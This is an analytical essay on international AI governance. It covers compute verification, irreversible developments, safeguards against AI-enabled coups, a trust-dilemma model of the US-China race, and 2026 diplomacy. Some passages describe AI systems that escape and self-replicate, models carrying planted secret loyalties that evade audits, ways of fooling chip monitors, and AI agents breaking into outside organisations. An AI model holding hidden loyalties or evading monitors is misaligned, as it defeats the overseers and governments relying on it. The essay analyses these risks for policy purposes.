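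Partial checks could still be worthwhile, even though they can't guarantee that states are keeping their commitments. If victims independently discovered 20 breaches and developers had reported only 15 of them, other governments would know that reporting was unreliable. An audit that usually finds crude secret loyalties in AI systems would force anyone trying to plant one to use better methods.

Military computing could leave a large gap in the rules for data centres. Harack and colleagues suggest research into portable data centres that inspectors could verify and monitor even after an army had moved them to an undisclosed location. If that failed, governments might exempt military sites, including some that other states would most want to inspect.

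Even perfect verification would show only that states were following the rule as written. If a dangerous model needed less than 10²⁴ FLOP, a state could build it while inspectors correctly confirmed that everyone was below the cap. Baker and colleagues describe choosing effective technical rules as a separate unsolved problem.

### The closing window

Verification may also come too late. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, examines how governments could lose the means to restrain AI even if they all came to want restraint. Barnett, who wrote the paper, works at MIRI and bases his account of what restraint requires on MIRI's draft halt, which he helped to write. He describes 15 developments that could make restraint harder, including the spread of untracked chips, better training methods, the creation of dangerous models and a loss of political support.

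He rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse: the discovery of a more efficient algorithm, the discovery of a new approach to AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of its weights, and the escape of a system that can run and copy itself without human help. Those he considers reversible include a refusal to allow inspections, companies' political influence, weak enforcement, and methods for fooling chip monitors. A government that refuses inspections can still agree to them after a crisis, but by then they may no longer work.

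Creating a dangerous model would make verification much harder, because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips could run the result. Inspectors who had watched large data centres would then have to watch very small ones. Deleting the model would not undo this, even if its developer was honest, because ordinary training creates many copies on different machines and the developer could not prove to other governments that none had survived.

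Better algorithms would also reduce the amount of hardware that inspectors need to detect. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the higher rate, a training run that would take 16 H100s two years when an agreement began would take them only 12 days if started one year later. The estimates vary too widely for anyone to say with confidence how long inspecting large clusters would remain useful.

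The delay in building verification has the same effect. Suppose states began the five years of work that Harack and colleagues have in mind, intending to watch for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute needs fell only threefold a year, a capability that required such a run at the start would require about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at the end. The finished system might work as designed and still miss anyone who built the capability it was meant to prevent. States would have to start building verification before they were sure they needed it, slow down research in the meantime, or accept that they could watch only the most advanced systems.

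Baker and colleagues prefer the last of these. They think states probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely, so inspectors should focus on the newest capabilities and give governments time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more achievable than MIRI's, but it depends on defences being possible. Time to patch hospital computers is valuable against an AI-assisted hacker, but would be worth much less against a system that nobody could control.

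Barnett's ratings are his own judgements, and he says that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible for measures that are easy to take and keep choices open, but uncertainty alone does not justify every precaution. His argument is less relevant to governments that would accept much weaker assurance, such as that from legal liability and companies' own safety reports. He also assumes, as the draft halt does, that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous.

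He recommends tracking chips, limiting the spread of chipmaking equipment, funding monitoring devices, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and starting talks between the United States and China. Most of this would place little burden on AI companies today. But he also wants governments to discourage small buyers from owning AI chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies, which would make the chips easier to track. A small country that followed this advice would depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026.

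States could avoid some of that conflict by first collecting the records that would be hardest to reconstruct later. Factories could register every new advanced chip without limiting who bought it, and governments could exchange summaries without opening their data centres. Governments could decide later whether to set training limits or send inspectors. If they delay registering chips, investigators may eventually have more unrecorded chips to find.

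## Support against AI-enabled coups, and whom it would protect

Other states could use a complete register of AI chips to see how many a president controlled, but not whether he was using them to get rid of his parliament. Help against that kind of misuse has only been suggested, and no agreement in force commits states to provide it. Ordinary coups provide some evidence about whether outside support works and whom it keeps in power, because regional organisations have banned them, punished them and occasionally sent troops to stop them.

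### Pledges not to subvert one another

The simplest commitment would be for states to promise not to use AI to seize, disable or secretly steer each other's governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States could reassure countries that might otherwise attack out of fear of its AI. One suggestion is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. A model trained to follow such a specification should refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, even if its own government asked.

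The paper acknowledges that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. Whoever holds the model weights could also retrain the model not to refuse. Several countries acting together might be able to adopt stronger restraints than one alone, but the paper raises the concern that rivals could use the idea to press the United States into promises that go well beyond respecting sovereignty.

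*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a "sovereignty guarantee" that AI chips themselves would enforce. A state could bind itself not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, and could extend similar protection to countries without nuclear weapons. According to the paper, leading states would much prefer this to an agreement to preserve the balance of power, because they could keep most of the benefits of developing AI.

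A ban on subversion would be harder to build into a chip than a ban on a type of weapon, because advising an embassy on which foreign politicians to befriend takes much the same AI work as planning to install a puppet. A workable pledge would probably have to name a few banned acts, such as breaking into another state's official systems or planting a secret loyalty in AI sold to its army. It would also have to exclude foreign broadcasting and shelter for dissidents, or autocrats would cite it against both. Neither paper drafts these limits, which are an inference from the problem.

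### Extending domestic safeguards across borders

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends rules for legitimate use of AI, wider access to it, more transparency and divided authority. It mentions foreign governments only briefly. The table separates the international steps the report itself proposes from extensions that seem to follow from its reasoning. None of the measures in the table is in use as a safeguard against coups.

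| Safeguard at home | Version across borders | Whose step |
|---|---|---|
| Several bodies share decisions about AI development | A joint committee of states, or frontier developers and chip suppliers in several countries | Forethought |
| Legislators and auditors can use systems that give strategic advice | Foreign governments can use them too | Forethought |
| Developers disclose what their systems can do and who uses them | Allied countries receive the information where possible | Forethought |
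| Legislature and courts oversee any centralised AI project | Allied nations help to oversee it | Forethought |
| Contracts forbid the use of government AI for a coup | Exporting states require these terms in every sale of military or government AI | Inference |
| Several places store a digital fingerprint of the approved model | A partner state stores one of them | Inference |
| An AI system alerts independent people if somebody asks it to help with a coup | One of those people is abroad | Inference |

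Forethought cites the wartime Quebec Agreement as a precedent for the joint committee. Under that agreement, American, British and Canadian representatives jointly managed the development of nuclear weapons. The United States excluded its partners after the war, so a committee is a weak check unless its members keep something the host needs.

Contract terms look more promising for countries that buy their AI. Forethought points out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. If those terms required two officials to approve orders to armed drones, a president who wanted to remove the rule would have to persuade the supplier. He could put much less pressure on a foreign company than on one in his own capital. The supplier's government could still override the terms, and the protection fails if another exporter will sell the same drones without conditions.

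Partners could help a small country meet Forethought's rule that armies should develop military AI with systems from several independent projects. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would need at least two foreign suppliers. They would also have to check which AI those suppliers used themselves, because two contractors that wrote their software with the same company's AI could pass on the same hidden flaw.

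Stix and colleagues want developers to give relevant government agencies a description of a highly capable system before using it internally. If an allied government also received it, the president could not dismiss everyone who had read it. Developers and intelligence services would object to sharing some of these details, and a foreign government might use them to catch up in AI development.

These measures rely on independent institutions. Forethought wrote its safeguards for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more widely. Giving information to "all major parties" does little good in a one-party state.

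### Forensic help during and after an attempt

Coup plotters often win by making their success look inevitable, so that nobody wants to be the last to resist. Forethought warns that somebody with much better hacking tools than anyone else could break into military communications and create that impression.

On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin took over state television and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon. He was safe and rallying loyal troops, a source close to him told AFP (Vanguard, *Calm returns to Cotonou with Beninese coup plotters on the run*, 2025). With current AI, the soldiers could also have broadcast a fake video of him resigning. A neighbouring government with a secure line to the president could have exposed the fake within minutes. States could set up such lines now and agree on how a leader would prove his identity and show that nobody was forcing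 him to speak.

Foreign experts could also help trace a break-in or examine a suspect model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model detected more planted loyalties once they knew whom the model might serve, but still missed most of them. Checking the training data was much more reliable. An intelligence service that named the suspected beneficiary would therefore help somewhat, but a developer's government could help much more by giving the experts access to the training records.

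A president who planted the loyalty himself could bury a report that foreign investigators gave only to him. An agreement could instead require the investigators to give their report to the main parties in the legislature, the highest court and the army's legal service on the same day. Forethought recommends informing several branches and parties at home, and the agreement would extend this to foreign evidence. Most presidents would be reluctant to sign, but one about to leave office might want the agreement to bind his successor.

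### Recognition, compute and model access

Other states can also make power less valuable to a usurper. Open Society Foundations (2005) presents the argument that when foreign governments recognise a ruler, they let him borrow in the country's name and sell its natural resources. These privileges go to whoever gains control, so they reward coups, and a later democratic government still has to repay the debts.

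By the same reasoning, recognition now also brings the privilege of access to imported chips, rented compute and the best models. States could agree to withhold this access from anyone who took power through an AI-enabled coup. Extending the argument to AI in this way is an inference, but the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that withholding access is plausible in practice.

A cut-off would do much less against a usurper who had the model weights and enough chips of his own, since he would lose only later improvements. Hospitals and tax offices might suffer more than he would, so partners would need to exempt essential services and watch for police work disguised as hospital use. In a country that leads AI development, the usurper would be the supplier and could threaten to cut everyone else off.

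Refusal to recognise a coup government also tends to weaken with time. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, Roberto Micheletti's government withstood foreign pressure and held elections that November. Within about two years, most countries had recognised the winner, Porfirio Lobo. After soldiers seized power in Niger in 2023, the regional bloc, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), imposed sanctions and threatened to invade, but did not invade. Vanguard's *Why West African troops overturned Benin's coup but watched others succeed* (2025) suggests that isolation and empty threats may have made matters worse, because the junta survived and took Niger out of ECOWAS.

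### Whether anti-coup clauses deter coups

Many regional organisations have a democracy clause, under which members agree to penalise a state whose constitutional government is overthrown. Cases like Honduras, where a coup took place, cannot show whether these clauses work, because when deterrence succeeds no coup happens. Wobig (2013), in *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, therefore asks whether the international response to the Honduran coup, though it failed in Honduras, dissuaded plotters in other countries.

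A 2015 econometric study compared 40 regional integration organisations worldwide. Countries in organisations with democracy clauses had fewer coups, less democratic backsliding and more democratic gains. The study's explanation is that closer trade gives members more reason to defend each other's institutions and makes sanctions more painful for a country that breaks the rules.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. Governments that feel secure may be readier to accept a clause, in which case their stability would explain both the clause and the lack of coups. The evidence also comes from a favourable period. Africa Center's *Combating Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1950–2014* credited regional penalties with much of the long decline in African coups. But since 2020, soldiers have taken power in Burkina Faso, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Niger, all then members of ECOWAS and subject to its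 protocol on democracy.

A powerful neighbour may do more to protect a government from a coup than a formal anti-coup clause. *Safeguarding the promise of integration* (2023) argues that an economically dominant member state helps prevent and defeat coups, particularly in organisations that have no formal ban on them. The intervention in Benin fits this account, since a former West African minister told AFP that it depended heavily on Nigeria's willingness to act. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a dominant neighbour would be the country that supplies the chips and models. But no such country could discipline the United States or China after a coup.

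#### Coups that need few people

The evidence applies only partly to AI-enabled coups, because outside pressure works largely by changing the minds of people the plotters need. World Politics Review's *Making Coups History* argues that the mere expectation of foreign support can shift the balance between elected leaders and their attackers. In Benin, about a dozen plotters seized the television station and a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. A scholar who maintains a dataset of coups thinks ECOWAS's military intervention persuaded anyone still undecided that the loyalists would win (Modern Ghana, *Benin's failed coup*).

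AI could remove much of this effect by reducing the number of people a plot needs. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, who decide independently, and each is 95% likely to join. The chance that all of them join is 36%. If the threat of foreign punishment makes each only 85% likely to join, that chance falls to 4%. But if AI replaces all but two of them, the same threat reduces the chance only from 90% to 72%.

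Real plotters watch one another, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. Robots that obey only one man would not change sides when Nigerian jets arrived. Foreign forces could still destroy or disable the robots, but that would be closer to war than to reassuring a wavering garrison.

Economic penalties would remain more effective, since even a ruler with an obedient AI workforce may need imported chips, fuel or food. They would also affect a plotter before he acted, while he still depended on engineers and officers who could refuse to help. Support against AI-enabled coups therefore has to come mostly beforehand, when a foreign government can still insist on divided command or a second supplier. Forethought expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who might never attempt a coup without an opening.

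### When the government is the danger

A promise to defend governments against AI-enabled coups assumes that the government is the victim. If the head of state is the one staging the coup, he can claim that the judges who object are rebels, and the promise would put foreign experts, intelligence and perhaps troops on his side.

Leaders may want such a promise for that reason. Cottiero (2020), in *Cooperation in the Shadow of Future Crisis*, models regional organisations as mutual insurance clubs. In this model, a leader who fears a coup helps others now because he may need help later, and the insurance is especially valuable to leaders guilty of serious human rights violations. Nigeria, which led the rescue of Benin's president, had reason to want such insurance. Hessoun (2026), in *Face à la contagion des coups d'État ouest-africains*, reports that Nigeria had broken up a military plot to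 overthrow its own president, Bola Tinubu.

The political scientist Maria Debre has tested whether such clubs prolong autocracies. Her earlier study covered 120 autocratic regimes and 70 regional organisations from 1946 to 2010. She scored each organisation from 1 (highly democratic) to 21 (highly autocratic), based on its other members. To compare how long the regimes lasted, she used survival analysis, which estimates how a factor changes the risk of an event over time. The data included 101 transitions to democracy and 111 cases in which one autocratic regime replaced another.

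Membership in a more autocratic organisation was associated with a significantly lower risk of democratisation. In Debre's model, a regime in a highly autocratic organisation survived for about 70 years before democratising, compared with about 40 years for a regime in an organisation that scored low on autocracy. Membership had no significant effect on the risk that another autocratic group would take over, for example in a military coup. Debre suggests that rulers unite against popular uprisings because these can spread to neighbouring autocracies, whereas a palace coup usually threatens only one ruler.

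The result held when she controlled for economic growth, natural resources, regime type and the share of autocracies in the region. It could still partly reflect selection, since autocrats choose which organisations to join and the more durable autocrats may choose each other. Her later book extends the data to cover 72 organisations from 1945 to 2020, according to a review published by the CIA (2025). Zeppelin University's *Maria J. Debre* lists the kinds of help she found, including defence against pro-democracy protesters, approval of flawed elections and protection from the effects of sanctions.

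Zimbabwe is a clear example of this pattern. In 2008 the Southern African Development Community supported President Robert Mugabe through an election crisis that would otherwise very probably have brought the opposition to power. The organization did not intervene in 2017, when members of his own party removed him with the army's help.

A mutual support mechanism among autocrats might therefore do little against a general with obedient drones, but help a ruler use AI surveillance against his citizens. The older kinds of help would also take less effort, because monitoring software is easier to share than riot police. A ruler whose AI already did all his police work might need less foreign help than Debre's autocrats did, but he would still benefit from recognition and trade.

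AI could also make the arrangement last much longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could store and copy its AI supporters, which would always stay loyal, and that "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement between states. Forethought notes that if coup leaders controlled only one country, outsiders could stop them from making their rule permanent, unless a non-interference treaty had also become permanent. A pledge not to subvert other governments is close to such a treaty, so it should expire unless each country's legislature renews it.

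Stopping a coup is not always good for democracy, since soldiers sometimes remove dictators. Research on coups finds that mass protest makes a move towards democracy more likely, and that a coup during the protests almost doubles this effect. Without mass protest, a successful coup tends to make a country more autocratic. An AI-enabled coup needs few soldiers and no mass protest, so there is less reason to expect a good outcome from one than from a coup during a popular uprising.

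### Who may call for help

A pact must say whose request for help counts. The same question arises in international law over intervention by invitation, in which troops may enter another country if its government consents. The hard cases are those in which two groups claim to be the government. States could accept the request of whoever controls the country, or of whoever has the lawful right to govern, even if that person has lost control. In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas Franck defended an emerging right to democratic governance, which would strengthen the case for the second approach, and lawyers have argued about it since.

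In Benin, both answers pointed to Talon, which made the decision easy. According to *Democracy Survives* (Oso, Nnorom and colleagues, 2025), the foreign ministry asked Nigeria in writing for immediate air support to protect the constitutional order. It made a second request for surveillance and rapid intervention under Benin's coordination, and also asked for ground troops "strictly for missions approved by the Beninese Command authority". Nigeria's President Tinubu said his forces had acted within the ECOWAS protocol on democracy. *When the army comes knocking*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that troops from Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone joined Nigeria's in a regional force. France helped with surveillance and logistics.

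The written limits in Benin are worth copying, because foreign engineers who entered an army's AI systems to remove a hidden loyalty could easily leave behind one of their own. An invitation could confine them to named systems, require local staff to record everything they did, and expire after a few days. But the limits in Benin protected only its government from the Nigerians and did nothing to protect citizens from that government.

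That mattered because Benin was no longer a secure democracy. Two major datasets classify it as an electoral autocracy from 2019, when the authorities kept opposition candidates out of a parliamentary election and shut down the internet. Talon won again in 2021 amid an opposition boycott. But he had said he would not seek an unconstitutional third term, and by November 2026 Africa Intelligence's *President Wadagni refines military strategy in face of jihadist insurgency* (2026) described Romuald Wadagni as president. The rescue did not keep Talon in office beyond his term, though a handover does not prove the election was fair.

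In Bahrain in 2011, King Hamad asked the Gulf Cooperation Council for help against mass protests, and Saudi Arabia sent troops as part of the council's joint force. In Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, soldiers removed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and stopped the vote count just before the results of an election he seemed set to lose. Some observers call this a "ceremonial" coup, staged to hide an unwelcome result.

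The table shows who would get help in four cases, depending on whether a pact followed the head of state, the announced election result or the regional organisation.

| Case | The head of state decides | The announced result decides | The regional organisation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benin, 2025 | Talon | Talon, elected amid a boycott | Talon |
| Bahrain, 2011 | The king | Nobody, as the king is unelected | The king |
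| Zimbabwe, 2008 | Mugabe | Whoever controls the count | Mugabe |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2025 | Embaló | Nobody, as there was no result | Nobody had reversed the coup by December |

A request from the executive is quick, which matters because Benin's attempted coup was over within a day. But it is a poor test of whether to send help. Under that test, outside support would have gone to the king against protesters, and might have restored a president who was about to lose an election. The test also fails completely if the plotters capture the leader. AFP's sources thought Talon's freedom to call for help was perhaps the most important reason help came to Benin.

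Election results are a better test of whom citizens want, but only if someone independent counts the votes. Ginsburg's *Democracies and International Law* recounts how Yahya Jammeh took power in the Gambia in a 1994 coup and ruled for 22 years, winning four elections by implausibly widening margins. Members of a pact that accepted announced results would have had to defend him. Outside observers could help by keeping their own copies of local counts. In a case like Guinea-Bissau's, soldiers might stop the national count but could not erase copies held abroad.

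A legislature is the natural body to call for help against a president. Its members may be in hiding or under arrest when they need to vote, so they could authorize a small cross-party committee in advance to make the request. The committee would have to include the opposition, because in a parliament like the one elected in Benin in 2019, every member might side with the president.

Courts are slower and easier to ignore. When the Southern African Development Community's tribunal ruled against Zimbabwe's government on human rights, member states disbanded it. Debre also found no significant difference in regime survival between organisations with and without regional courts, although her measure of a court's authority was crude. A court would be more useful for reviewing help within a few weeks than for starting it within hours.

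That leaves an outside body, which can act even when every institution in the country is captured. The organisations in the table mostly backed the incumbent, so the body's membership is crucial. That membership can also change after the pact begins. *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership* reports that autocratic clubs have returned in Southeast Asia and southern Africa. *Understanding Authoritarian Regionalism* points out that support from an organisation looks more respectable than support from a single friendly dictator. A bad decision by such a body could therefore do more harm.

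No single test works in all these cases, but a pact could use different tests for different kinds of help. The executive could ask on its own for a warning, help in repairing hacked hospitals or confirmation that a broadcast was fake, since these do little to strengthen a ruler against his people. Access to the army's AI, surveillance tools or foreign troops could require a second request from a legislative committee that included the opposition. If the executive was the suspect, the committee and an outside body could together ask for a forensic investigation, but not an invasion. This division is an inference from the cases, and no organisation has adopted it for AI. Its main weakness is delay, because plotters could arrest the committee before it made a request.

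States can also protect people without deciding who governs. Nigeria gave asylum to Fernando Dias da Costa, an opposition leader from Guinea-Bissau. In an AI-enabled coup, states could give similar help to the engineer who found the AI system's hidden loyalty or the officials who kept the original voting records. This could preserve the evidence others would need to restore a government, though it would not restore one by itself.

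### Commitments that unlike governments could accept

Supporters of a broader pact can reply that governments can agree to keep certain groups out of power even if they disagree about who should rule. Democracies and autocracies both have reason to fear an army whose robots secretly obey a foreign company. Forethought similarly argues that because none of today's leaders knows who will be in a position to seize power with AI, even the strongest have an interest in making such a takeover difficult.

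Members of such a pact might promise not to plant secret loyalties in AI they sell to each other, or use AI to break into each other's command systems. They might also promise to warn every known customer when they find a compromised model, and not to stop a member from buying from a second supplier. None of these promises would require a member to hold elections or defend another government by force.

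Debre's findings give some reason to doubt that autocrats would keep such promises. If the autocrats' clubs she studies do little against military coups because those coups do not spread, a ruler may not bother to warn a neighbour about a disloyal general. But a compromised model used by ten armies threatens ten rulers, so each has a selfish reason to want warnings, much as autocrats share an interest in stopping protests from spreading. The promise to warn customers therefore seems more likely to be kept than a general promise to help against coups. The seller has the weakest motive to keep it, because a warning would expose its own product and perhaps its own spies.

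These promises could still entrench a ruler. If a dictator's robots were secretly loyal to a foreign company, removing that loyalty would make them obey him more reliably. A promise not to plant such loyalties has a similar effect, though foreign experts would not be helping to improve his control. Democracies would also give up a possible way to disable an army that was attacking its own people. But keeping hidden access is dangerous, since a thief or a rival could find it and use it too.

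A narrow pact could reduce foreign subversion and hidden control by suppliers, but it would do almost nothing to stop a ruler from using AI against his own institutions. He would have little reason to accept Forethought's rule that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, because it would restrain him. The argument about not knowing who will seize power is also weaker for someone who already commands the army.

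Democracies could add a stricter agreement among themselves that required divided command and let a member's opposition ask for an outside audit. They would need to agree in advance how to suspend a member that stopped being democratic, with that member having no vote on its suspension. Otherwise a ruler who had already seized power could use the agreement to ask the others for help.

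## Whether the leading AI powers would take part

Democracies could agree to help each other against AI-enabled coups without the consent of the US or Chinese government, but they could not limit frontier AI without it, because American and Chinese companies build most frontier systems. Whether either government would accept a limit depends on how much it expects to gain by winning the AI race, how much it would lose by holding back alone, and how much it trusts the other to hold back too.

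### The race as a trust dilemma

The argument for racing is that a state that comes second would be at its rival's mercy, so a government should race whatever its rival does. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states with superintelligence would completely dominate states without it. Later that year a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

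In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. Rivals would have the same reason as under MAIM to attack the project before it is finished. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that might have kept up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

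The winner might also lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is. They point out that a lead is decisive only if progress is too fast for rivals to catch up, and that such fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even a controlled system would concentrate power and make a domestic coup more likely.

On this view, each government would rather that nobody built superintelligence than win the race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. Both a race and mutual restraint are stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a race is the only stable outcome, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

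Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, 2 to a state that races alone and 0 to one that holds back alone. (Their printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. The threshold is that low because they value mutual restraint five times as much as victory, and a supporter of racing would dispute that valuation.

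### How much trust restraint needs

Less lopsided payoffs make the dispute clearer. The illustrative numbers below show what one state gets, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p must be at least 2/3.

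The general rule for a trust dilemma is:

minimum p = L ÷ (L + G)

L is what a state loses by restraining instead of racing when its rival races, here 2 − 0 = 2. G is what it gains by restraining instead of racing when its rival restrains, here 4 − 3 = 1. The payoffs are different in the next table.

| Change to the payoffs | Minimum chance that the rival restrains |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| Aid from other states raises "restrain alone" from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
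| The state is ahead, so "both race" is worth 3 to it | 3/4 |
| The state is behind, so "both race" is worth only 1 to it | 1/2 |
| "Race alone" is worth 5 | Restraint never pays |
| "Race alone" is worth 5, but other states impose a penalty of 1.5 on any state that races | 1/2 |

Aid makes it less disastrous for a state to hold back on AI while another races ahead. Allies might share their computers and cyber-defences with the state that held back, for example. But even a small benefit from aid depends on the racing state's advantage building up gradually. If that state suddenly had a weapon that nobody could resist, allies could offer little help.

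When victory is worth 5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as Aschenbrenner's argument implies. Aid worth one point does not change this, because racing still scores one point higher in every case. A penalty can change it by making racing less attractive, but only if someone is strong enough to impose it on the United States or China.

Whether victory is worth 3 or 5 depends largely on how dangerous it is to win. If a safe victory is worth 6 and a war or loss of control is worth 0, racing alone is worth 3 when the chance of disaster is one in two, and 5 when it is one in six. Racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, which is worth 4, once the chance of disaster falls below one in three. Two officials with the same view of China could therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

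Leaders may also have different payoffs from their citizens. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a drawback of winning, but a president who expected to hold that power might count it as a benefit. He could then value winning at 5, while most voters would value it at 3.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States chooses to race. It thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would reverse the decision only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%, which would require good but not perfect verification.

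Katzke and Futerman are right that imperfect checks can be enough when both sides want to comply. To explain why arms control agreements are still uncommon, they cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to help an enemy. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, which seems optimistic given how hard it is to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. They accept that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would make control harder.

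They also expect an agreement to need little enforcement because no rational state would want to break it. That reasoning does not apply to a government that values victory at 5, and one such government would be enough to restart the race.

### What governments agreed in 2026

It is hard to tell from a government's behaviour whether it would hold back if it trusted its rival, because while trust is low it races just as hard either way. A state that would hold back should want mutual inspection, while one that never would should avoid it. Nothing the United States and China agreed in 2026 provides for inspection, so that year's diplomacy is weak evidence of whether either would hold back. The diplomacy is also easy to overstate, because some of the reported agreements are known only from officials' accounts.

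| Event | Published text | What depends on officials' accounts | The US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | A statement with named signatories | Nothing important | Neither signed at the launch |
| US-China summit in Washington, late September | Announcements by both governments of an AI incident channel | Which incidents the channel covers | Both took part |
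| Shenzhen meetings, 19 November | A declaration with Russia that does not mention AI | A pledge on military AI | Both took part |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | A call to begin talks | How far governments support it | The US planned to send a diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts |

#### The Call for Control

Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched the Call after AI agents broke into outside organisations. It asks companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds (defined levels of ability that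 trigger an agreed duty).

The Call creates no such institution. It is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and does not make testing compulsory worldwide (Hindustan Times, 2026). Governments would still have to negotiate all of that.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 people, who represent 20 states and the European Commission. None represents the United States, China, the United Kingdom or France, though reports have differed on whether France signed. By 20 November the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), which does not name the newcomers, so France might have joined later. The Call is also easy to confuse with the Paris Call for AI Security, a separate text from a summit that President Emmanuel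 Macron hosted.

Most of the thirty-two states that signed gave up little by doing so. Kenya and Iceland, for example, have no frontier AI project to stop. The signatures are good evidence that many governments want somebody to control frontier AI, but they show almost nothing about whether the states that lead its development would hold back.

#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have conducted most of their AI diplomacy with each other. In May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a government dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*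 (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The two sides have not publicly settled how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, Veja still expected the details in the coming days (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). The two sides have agreed to the channel, but nothing published so far shows that it is operating.

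A hotline could still help prevent retaliation for an accident. But a government that intended to race for advanced AI would want this protection too, so its willingness to use a hotline is little evidence that it would accept limits.

#### What happened in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and then held a summit with Vladimir Putin. The four points of the three-way summit's declaration concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear weapons, and none mentions AI (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The three governments published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of countries and leaders (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times,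 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

The day after Trump and Xi met, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had reached an agreement on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports more than one version of what he said. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in major military actions, and later that no major operation should start without a human.

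These promises differ widely, and without a written text neither army knows what it has promised. A drone that chose its own targets mid-battle would break the broadest version, but it might be allowed under the last one if a general had ordered the operation. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and even the narrowest of Bessent's versions would go further.

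China's account is more general. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said that AI must always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China also promised more cooperation on AI in its official summary of the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good, but rejected global regulation the same day.

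Bessent also said Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, and that keeping the lead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His remarks suggest that Washington sees the race this way. In the game above, a government with this view values a continued race more highly and needs more trust before it holds back.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI arms control because it is the weaker side, which should make a limit more attractive to it. But China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its own arsenal is much smaller, and it is still building more. It might refuse an AI cap for the same reason if the cap would preserve an American lead. Xi has called for cooperation but has not said publicly what limit he would accept.

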